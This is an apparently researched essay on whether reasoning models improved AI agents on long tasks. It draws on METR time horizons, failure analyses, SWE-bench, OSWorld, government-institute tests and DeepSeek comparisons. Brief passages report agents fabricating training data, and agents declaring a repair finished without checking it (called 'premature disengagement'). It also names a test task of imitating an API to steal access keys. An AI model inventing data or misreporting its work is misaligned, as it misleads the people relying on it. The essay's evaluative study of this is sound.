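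### Which faults were faults of reasoning

Some failures clearly came from poor reasoning, because more careful thought could have prevented them with the same tools and information. An agent told to count the dogs in a photograph decided to train its own image-recognition model, then made up the training data. Another wrongly concluded that its password for a telephone service was invalid. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, GPT-4 took the answer from a shop's home page, which ranked products by recent purchases, instead of producing the annual report.

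Other failures clearly did not come from poor reasoning. More thought does not repair a faulty browsing tool, and GPT-4's refusals came from its safety training. Two of METR's runs failed because the agent described the steps without taking them, or gave advice on a problem it was supposed to solve. These look like the habits of a chatbot, which one would expect if the models had never practised taking actions.

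The lost fact about Harvard is harder to classify as a fault of reasoning or of the scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues treated such omissions as poor self-understanding, because the model did not seem to account for its subagent lacking the information, which would make this a reasoning fault. But the problem arose only because the scaffold split the work between separate contexts. An agent that did its own research would still have had the word "Harvard" in its prompt.

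Repeated actions were among the most common faults, and their cause is the most open to dispute. In one WebArena run, GPT-4 kept typing "DMV area" into a search box. The page showed that the box already contained those words, and the prompt included the previous action, so GPT-4 had enough information to notice the mistake. That suggests a failure of reasoning. But the prompt included only one previous action, so GPT-4 could not see that it had typed the same words many times, and a person who remembered so little might also have tried again.

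A run by GPT-3.5 in the household game shows how several causes can combine. The task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. GPT-3.5 opened the first cabinet, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine the second one without first walking to it. The game replied that cabinet 1 was closed. GPT-3.5 apologised for the confusion, opened cabinet 1 again, found the same cloth, and kept repeating these steps for the rest of the printed record. The loop began within a few short messages, so missing context probably doesn't explain it. With better reasoning, GPT-3.5 might have worked out that it had to walk to the second cabinet first. A clearer reply from the game might also have helped, since METR's agents recovered from mistakes more often when the error message was informative. The apologies suggest a third cause, that the model was treating the game as a dissatisfied user.

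GPT-4 completed the same task, and Liu and colleagues credited its ability to reflect on its own assumptions. It searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, then declared that there was no soap in the room. The game did not recognise this as a command and returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 then looked on the countertop, where the soap was. In WebArena, declaring a task impossible ended the run, so the same behaviour there would have counted as giving up early.

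Training models to act did not reliably prevent loops either. Yang and colleagues used a small model for comparison that had learned the household game from expert demonstrations. Most of its unfinished runs still consisted of repeated, pointless actions, such as going to the same shelf dozens of times.

The temperature setting may also have contributed to the loops. METR's researchers and Liu and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely continuation every time. If a failed action barely changes the prompt, the model is likely to produce the same command again. Zhou and colleagues used a much more random setting, at which GPT-3.5's success rate was 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent at temperature 0. That comparison counts successes rather than loops, so it does not rule out the explanation.

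### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

METR later compared the failures of an ordinary model with those of a reasoning model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, took 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 by o1, mostly on software tasks, and assigned each run by hand to a single category:

| Main fault | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
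| Gave up early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Giving up early included submitting an answer without checking it. Repeated actions fell from 39 to 6 per cent of failures, a drop too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. The rise in giving up early is less certain.

o1 completed more tasks than GPT-4, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this might explain why it gave up more often, though they also allowed that it might be a peculiarity of o1. Harder tasks should give an agent more occasions to get stuck, so they do not easily explain why o1 repeated itself less. On its face, this is the best evidence from failure reports that reasoning models cured a fault that had crippled earlier agents.

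But the two models ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. o1's scaffold asked for a plan and then for six possible commands, three of which had to ignore the plan so that the ideas would vary. o1 scored all six twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average score. This procedure would probably reduce repetition with any model. METR used it because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as an agent generally. Its training in reasoning had evidently not been enough to make it a good agent in a simple loop.

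The two categories closest to poor reasoning, faulty logic and bad plans, made up 10 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 13 of o1's 32. The tasks o1 was given were harder, so it may still have reasoned better. But almost all of the improvement was a drop in repeated actions, the fault whose cause is least certain.

METR's reviewers also saw agents begin to escape from loops before o1 was released. In runs by other models, they noticed better recovery from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released four months before the o1 preview. On a task that involved repairing a small Python program, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never managed to correct it. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode, also damaged the file, first by adding code in the wrong place and then by duplicating parts of it. After several failed repairs, it rewrote the whole file from scratch. Kwa and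 colleagues gave counts only for GPT-4 and o1, so their figures do not show how much of the fall in repetition happened before o1.

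## Why small errors ruin long tasks, and what reasoning could change

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail at most long tasks, because a single uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, it completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent of the time at 99 per cent accuracy.

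Repairing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If the agent with 95 per cent accuracy catches and fixes four in five of its mistakes, only 1 per cent of its steps leave a lasting error, and it again succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A plan with fewer steps also helps. If the same agent can do the task in ten steps, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time without repairing anything.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can manage. An agent has an even chance of completing about 13 steps at 95 per cent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 per cent and 690 at 99.9 per cent. Steady progress that hardly shows on short questions could therefore turn an agent that mostly fails at long tasks into one that mostly succeeds. A sudden improvement in agents after o1 would not by itself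 show that they had gained a new ability.

### Where longer reasoning could help

Reasoning could help an agent make fewer errors, fix the ones it makes, and plan better. In the shop example, the agent might avoid setting Sunday to zero, notice the low weekly average afterwards, or read how the program calculates that average before editing anything.

Longer reasoning would not restore facts that the scaffold has dropped from the record, and it would not necessarily prevent malformed commands. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found unreadable replies in 21 per cent of runs by nine models, mostly older ones without reasoning training. Reading a screen is another separate skill. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

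Better base models and training on agent tasks could bring the same gains as reasoning. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, notes that larger models make fewer mistakes per step, although their mistakes still compound. *ReflectPO* (2026) describes a way to use records of agents' runs to train them to notice and correct their own mistakes.

### An agent's half-life

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied a version of this calculation to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its half-life equals its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts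 it will succeed half the time.

Ord proposed that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that the agent must succeed at all of them. He thought a good fit to the data would suggest that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

With a half-life of h, an agent succeeds at a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Its 80% horizon should therefore be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR's 2025 figures, in minutes, give shorter 80% horizons than that:

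| Model | Reasoning model? | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's rule | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 18.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 26.9 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 |
| o1 | Yes | 39.2 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 54.2 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 0.28 |
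| o3 | Yes | 92.2 | 29.7 | 20.4 | 0.22 |

The gaps mean that these agents failed at fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. With a constant rate, o3 would have succeeded at 20-minute tasks 86 per cent of the time, rather than 80. All six predictions fall within METR's wide uncertainty ranges. But all 22 models in the same data fall short of 0.32. That is unlikely to be chance, though a peculiarity of the tasks could have affected them all.

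The reasoning models have longer horizons than the two ordinary models in the table, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, but two of their ratios are lower than those models' ratios and two are higher. If reasoning had made agents much better at recovering late in a task, we might expect it to change how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but these figures show no consistent change.

Part of the gap comes from how METR fitted its curves. In a March 2026 research note, METR reported a fitting mistake that had generally lowered 80% horizons. Errors in the estimated human times also lower them, as do occasional failures at very easy tasks.

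In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents' failure rates fall over the course of a task. A fit of a more flexible curve, the Weibull, persuaded him. Its parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. The fit gave a k of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies that an agent's 80% horizon is only 0.15 times its 50% horizon. For agents, k had changed little as models improved.

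### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes, or that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord's first paper had already mentioned in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and faces equal numbers of each. It completes 45 per cent of one-hour tasks. Ord's rule then predicts 20 per cent for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 36 per cent, nearly all of them easy. Its failure rate appears to fall, even though it is constant within each task.

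Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves in use, which plot success against task length, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. These curves therefore can't show whether an agent repairs its errors.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83 per cent of cases, an AI that attempted one of METR's tasks several times either succeeded every time or failed every time. The figure would be about 60 per cent if the chance of success depended only on the task's length and the attempts were independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from tasks the agent cannot do, rather than from random errors that are equally likely at every step. On such tasks, reasoning would help little unless it got the agent past the hard part.

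Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moss (2026) estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had given recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own estimates, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

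Zhao used METR's data on models' repeated attempts at tasks to estimate how the failure rate changes as a task goes on, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the estimates suggested that it rises. That result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the rise also disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

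### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues took a more direct approach by giving models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They supplied a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, which supports the view that better base models alone would have improved agents.

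Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so the steps were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a faulty record with more faults. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct record, but they also did worse after a faulty one.

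This could explain some of the loops that agents fell into in 2023. Each time GPT-3.5 opened the wrong cabinet, it added another example of opening that cabinet to its record. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that something similar had happened in 48 per cent of failures in ALFWorld, 33 per cent in WebShop and 20 per cent in GAIA. These estimates are rough, because an agent may also repeat an action when it can't find a better one.

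Qwen3 models in thinking mode resisted self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not give them this resistance, which suggests that trained reasoning provided a benefit that AutoGPT's short written thoughts did not.

However, the thinking models' record left out their earlier chains of thought, so the effect may have come from approaching each turn afresh rather than from the reasoning itself. Sinha and colleagues also reduced self-conditioning in Gemma3 12B, an ordinary Google model, by showing it only the most recent turns. A scaffold can do that without changing the model.

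In a second test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. Among other reasoning models, Grok 4 could add up to 384 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176. The contrast between V3 and R1 exaggerates the value of reasoning training, because ordinary models also did much better when they could write out their working, as the agents of 2023 already could.

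The task is very artificial. A real agent could use a calculator, and it usually has many possible actions and gets some feedback on whether they worked. The scoring also counted a run as a failure after one mistake, even if the model later corrected it. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

### Repairing errors

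Mittal's results also cast doubt on the assumption that steps are independent. Accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and the models rarely recovered from an error. Even so, in four artificial tasks, a curve of the same kind as pⁿ fitted better than the alternatives for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

In one of these tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to look up each link. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links but only 20 per cent of the time with eight. If pⁿ held, an agent that succeeded 20 per cent of the time with eight links would succeed only about 45 per cent of the time with four. Success on short tasks can therefore be a poor guide to performance on slightly longer ones.

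Mittal also found that shortening the record made models fail sooner, although it had helped Gemma in the adding task. This is probably because a model that has the latest running total no longer needs any earlier turns, while an agent repairing a program may still need something it read at the start.

Software can sometimes repair errors without any reasoning. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger and count the records with thinking turned off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added ten to one count in the model's record, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the software also put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. This repair relied on the software already having the correct count, which is easy to provide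 for a number of records, but software usually cannot detect that a shop's weekly average is wrong.

Reasoning can help more when nothing signals an error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, but they lost track of details when no error message prompted them. The low weekly average is an error of this unreported kind, unlike the shop program's crash.

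Some evidence suggests that thinking helps models find such errors. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could judge the steps in records of agents' runs. Gemini did substantially worse on the longest quarter of the runs with thinking off, but remained fairly stable with it on. However, finding a mistake in a finished record may be easier than noticing one's own during a task, and the agent still has to fix it.

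A more capable model doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors, while the strongest model corrected only 16.7 per cent, perhaps because the few errors it made were harder to fix. At those rates, the agent with 95 per cent accuracy on each step would complete between 43 and 47 per cent of its 20-step tasks, compared with 82 per cent if it corrected four errors in five.

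## Agent scores before and after the first reasoning models

METR's time horizons are the longest series of agent scores that covers models from both before and after o1. If capable agents depended on reasoning models, time horizons should have stayed nearly flat until September 2024 and then climbed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's first test had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a skilled person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Harder ones include fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours).

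Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of these tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.

Next, they fitted a curve to each model's results. It gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

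p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4 has an h of 5.4 minutes and a β of about 0.81, which gives it a 12% chance of completing a one-hour task. For o3, with an h of 92 minutes and a β of about 0.92, the chance is 60%.

To get confidence intervals, Kwa and colleagues repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The intervals are wide, largely because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for models.

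A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR timed also had little prior knowledge of the work, much like new employees, which can slow people considerably. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix faults in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

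### Growth without a reasoning model

METR reported these horizons for the main models up to o3:

| Released | Model | Reasoning model? | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | No | 9.2 | 4.4 to 18.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 18.2 | 9.3 to 35.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 22.1 | 11.4 to 40.1 |
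| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | No | 29.0 | 13.0 to 58.4 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 39.2 | 17.8 to 82.2 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 54.2 | 27.9 to 89.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Yes | 92.2 | 46.2 to 169.4 |

The horizon grew 5.4-fold from GPT-4 to the October 2024 Claude. METR ran both models in the same scaffold, so better software around the model does not explain the gain. From GPT-4 to o3, the horizon grew 17-fold, or 4.1 doublings. Growth up to the October Claude, which was not sold as a reasoning model, made up 2.4 of those doublings, or about 59 per cent. The October Claude also had a longer horizon than o1-preview, though their intervals overlap heavily.

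This is strong evidence against the idea that agents could hardly improve without reasoning models, but weaker evidence about *reliable* agents. The October Claude's 80% horizon was only 4.6 minutes, so it would fail about one in five tasks of even that length. o3's was 20.4 minutes. On that measure, the October Claude accounts for 51 per cent of the growth from GPT-4 to o3.

The share also depends on which model the series ends with. It is 85 per cent with o1, 73 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower still with later models.

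The wide intervals make the 59 per cent uncertain, but less so than they might suggest. If the other two horizons were correct, the October Claude's share would be 31 per cent with its true horizon at the bottom of its interval and 84 per cent with it at the top. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between models. If the test contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises, and a factor common to all of them cancels out of the calculation.

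The horizons of GPT-4 and the October Claude both fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI, so growth within it could mean little. Nguyen and Fithian, who discovered this, also estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). So 59 per cent is probably a fair estimate of the October Claude's share of the gain in ability, even if its horizon in minutes is misleading.

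Anthropic has not disclosed in detail how it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had no thinking mode, but Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning on programming problems, which may have brought some of the benefits of reasoning training. The calculation is therefore better evidence that agents could improve without models like o1 than that they could improve without any reasoning training. The other 41 per cent is not purely an effect of reasoning either, because METR used different scaffolds for o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

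METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and they are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was novel or a resource could run out. Each additional point lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. Agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks, but no task scored above 8 out of 16. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

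### Whether progress sped up

The horizon doubled every 242 days on average from GPT-4 to the October Claude, and every 105 days from the October Claude to o3. Taken alone, these figures suggest that reasoning models more than doubled the pace.

But the faster growth began before o1-preview. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4 and had a horizon only 1.7 times as long. Less than six weeks later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled GPT-4o's horizon, and its October upgrade more than tripled GPT-4o's. Between GPT-4o and that upgrade, the horizon doubled every 98 days, slightly faster than between the upgrade and o3. Each rate comes from just two models, so noise could change any of them considerably, but they don't suggest that the acceleration began with o1.

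Fitting a trend to many models reduces the noise. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days, and 104 days for 2024 models alone. They noted that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend, but said the gap was hard to distinguish from noise.

In January 2026, METR published revised estimates, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025:

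| Models included | Doubling time on the original tasks (days) | Doubling time on the revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Progress since 2023 was therefore faster than the long-run average, and progress since 2024 was faster still. But how much faster depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the larger set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 per cent to 3.5 minutes, while o3's rose by 29 per cent to 121 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It did not retest any models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period still uses their old scores.

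These figures also include the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier models, according to METR (2026), so the January trends are probably a little too steep. But a 20 per cent fall is only about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the growth since 2023.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people seems to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Individual horizons were much less secure, rising by 28 to 47 per cent after accounting for people's failed attempts. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, an untested bias that could affect the doubling time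 as well.

The starting point can matter more than any of these corrections. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, compared with METR's 104. Both figures can be right, because METR's original horizons doubled every 180 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1, but the leading models of early 2024 scored lower than that version of GPT-4. A trend that starts with those models therefore looks steeper.

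For 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that agents' time horizons doubled about every 135 days, faster than before. A large expansion of reinforcement learning could have brought horizons of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but there were no very large jumps.

Even a clear acceleration in late 2024 would not show that reasoning caused it, because companies were also improving their base models and training them to use tools, and METR was changing its scaffolds. The period "since 2024" begins more than eight months before o1-preview, so the doubling time for that period covers both ordinary and reasoning models.

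After o3, the series is even less useful for this purpose because all the models that set new records had reasoning training, which left no ordinary frontier model to compare them with. A better test compares closely related models with and without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Fixing software and using a desktop

The October Claude also kept up with the first reasoning models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix, with tests to check the result. The companies reported these scores for their own models:

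| Released | Model | Reasoning model? | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 33.4% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 41.3% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | No | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 48.9% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, but with thinking off | 62.3% |
| April 2025 | o3 | Yes | 69.1% |

The upgraded Claude beat o1-preview by almost eight points and tied with o1, which came out six weeks later. The reasoning models of 2025 scored much higher. Small differences in this table mean little, because each company used its own scaffold and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 issues. The gap between the upgraded Claude and o3 is too large to dismiss for those reasons, but o3 was also newer and had been trained to use tools.

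Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each issue would take a person. These horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, faster than on METR's own tasks. The difference may not be real, because the estimates seem too short for the easiest issues, which lowers the horizons of weaker models and makes later progress look faster.

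Reasoning models look better on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks. In October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9 per cent of them using screenshots alone, and 22.0 per cent when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8 per cent. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1 per cent for Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, compared with about 72 per cent for people. OpenAI had trained this model both to reason and to operate a computer, so its score does not show which part of the training helped.

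### The government institutes' test of o1

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes made a more even comparison shortly before o1's release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran o1, o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as agents in a simple loop like ReAct's, with tools such as a command line and a file editor. These are some of the results:

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
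|---|---|---|
| British institute's software tasks | 50% | 67% |
| Improving machine learning models (MLAgentBench) | 48% | 49% |
| Security challenges solved at least once in ten attempts (Cybench) | 45% | 35% |
| GAIA's easiest questions | 50% | 40% |
| GAIA's hardest questions | 26% | 12% |
| Working out the rule behind a function | 84% | 51% |
| Tasks with tools that may be faulty | 24% | 72% |

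MLAgentBench scores are averages on a scale where 0 per cent is the starting model or a simple baseline and 100 per cent is the best human result. The three leading models scored within about a point of each other, and GPT-4o scored only 24 per cent.

Reasoning seems to have helped o1 most on tasks where the hard part was working something out. The three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. It also kept solving more challenges as it used more steps, after the other models' progress had slowed, which is useful for an agent on a long task. However, its lead on Cybench was small compared with the margin of error.

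In the software tests, o1's ability to reason did not make it the best agent. But o1-preview scored 73 per cent on the same tasks, so o1's poor score with faulty tools is not a general weakness of reasoning models. The institutes had an early version of o1 that often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from these errors, but thought a version better suited to tools might have done better on many of the tests.

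The British institute's setup may also have favoured Claude on the software tasks, because its staff fixed serious faults in the agent after trial runs with GPT-4o and the October Claude. The comparison also covers few kinds of software work. Claude's largest advantage was on the task of building an imitation of Anthropic's programming interface to steal access keys, where it succeeded in six of ten attempts and o1 in three.

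These results fit METR's series reasonably well. The October Claude was about as good an agent as the first reasoning models, and sometimes better, while o1 was clearly stronger at some kinds of problems. But early o1 used tools poorly, so it isn't a fair test of what reasoning could add to an agent that already used them well.

### The limit of METR's measurements

METR's original tasks have since become too easy for the best models. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, when Cotra (2026) discussed the model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the estimate to seven hours and eleven minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a handful of them.

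In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online dashboard and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

In November, METR returned to the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models therefore still did worse at work that requires judgement than at programming, where a computer can check the answer. The 16-hour limit does not affect the comparison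 between GPT-4 and o3, since every horizon in that series is under two hours.

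## Experiments that add reasoning or take it away

The models in METR's series differ in several ways at once, and experiments can hold more of those differences constant. Some compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model made from it, while others run the same model with its reasoning turned up, down or off.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The nearest thing to a matched pair is DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that came out 25 days later. DeepSeek made both from the same base model and used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason at length. METR ran them in the same scaffold, with slight changes for each model, and did the same with DeepSeek's 2025 updates to both:

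| Model | Reasoning model? | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 18.5 (8.8 to 34.7) | 3.9 (1.5 to 8.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 26.9 (13.7 to 50.6) | 4.3 (1.7 to 10.2) |
| V3, March 2025 update | No | 23.1 (11.0 to 41.8) | 5.3 (2.3 to 10.9) |
| R1, May 2025 update | Yes | 31.2 (13.0 to 63.9) | 3.8 (1.1 to 11.5) |

R1's 50% horizon was 46% longer than V3's, and the updated R1's was 35% longer than the updated V3's. Each gain is about half a doubling, compared with the 2.4 doublings between GPT-4 and the October 2024 Claude. R1's 80% horizon was less than half a minute longer than V3's, and the updated R1's was shorter than the updated V3's. The 80% horizon is the better measure of reliability, so these results count against the view that reasoning gave agents the reliability they had lacked.

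The intervals overlap too much to establish a difference in either pair. The comparison is probably somewhat firmer than the intervals suggest, because the errors are correlated between models, as in METR's main series. But the 80% horizons are very uncertain, and the updated R1's could be anywhere from one to eleven minutes.

METR also allowed each R1 run 8 million tokens, compared with 2 million for each V3 run. Its preliminary analysis suggested that V3 would not have done much better with more tokens, so the lower limit probably doesn't explain V3's lower score. R1 took about eight times as much working time as V3 to reach its higher score. METR spent only about a day adapting its setup to each model, and a better scaffold might have changed the result in either direction.

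V3 also improved without becoming a reasoning model. The March update lengthened its 50% horizon by 25 per cent, more than half of the gain from V3 to R1. However, DeepSeek may have used lessons from R1 to make the update.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek had given R1 little reinforcement learning on software engineering. The pair is therefore a fairly good test of whether reasoning training helps an agent that has had little training in taking actions, and it seems to help a little. The pair does not show what the same training would add to a model already trained to use tools.

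### The overthinking study

Cuadron and colleagues suspected that reasoning models could be poor agents because they think when they ought to act. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in an open-source scaffold called OpenHands and collected about 4,000 trajectories (4,018 by the abstract's count and 3,908 by the results section's). They described three ways in which an agent can rely too much on its own reasoning:

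- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent keeps planning future steps and makes little progress on the task.
- **Rogue actions.** After an error, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting to see what the first one does.
- **Premature disengagement.** The agent stops because it has predicted that its repair works, or that the task is impossible, without checking.

The agent in the shop would commit the third fault if it set Sunday's average to zero and said the program was fixed without running it.

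Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repair had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer issues. For each extra point, the share of issues fixed was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 lower among ordinary ones.

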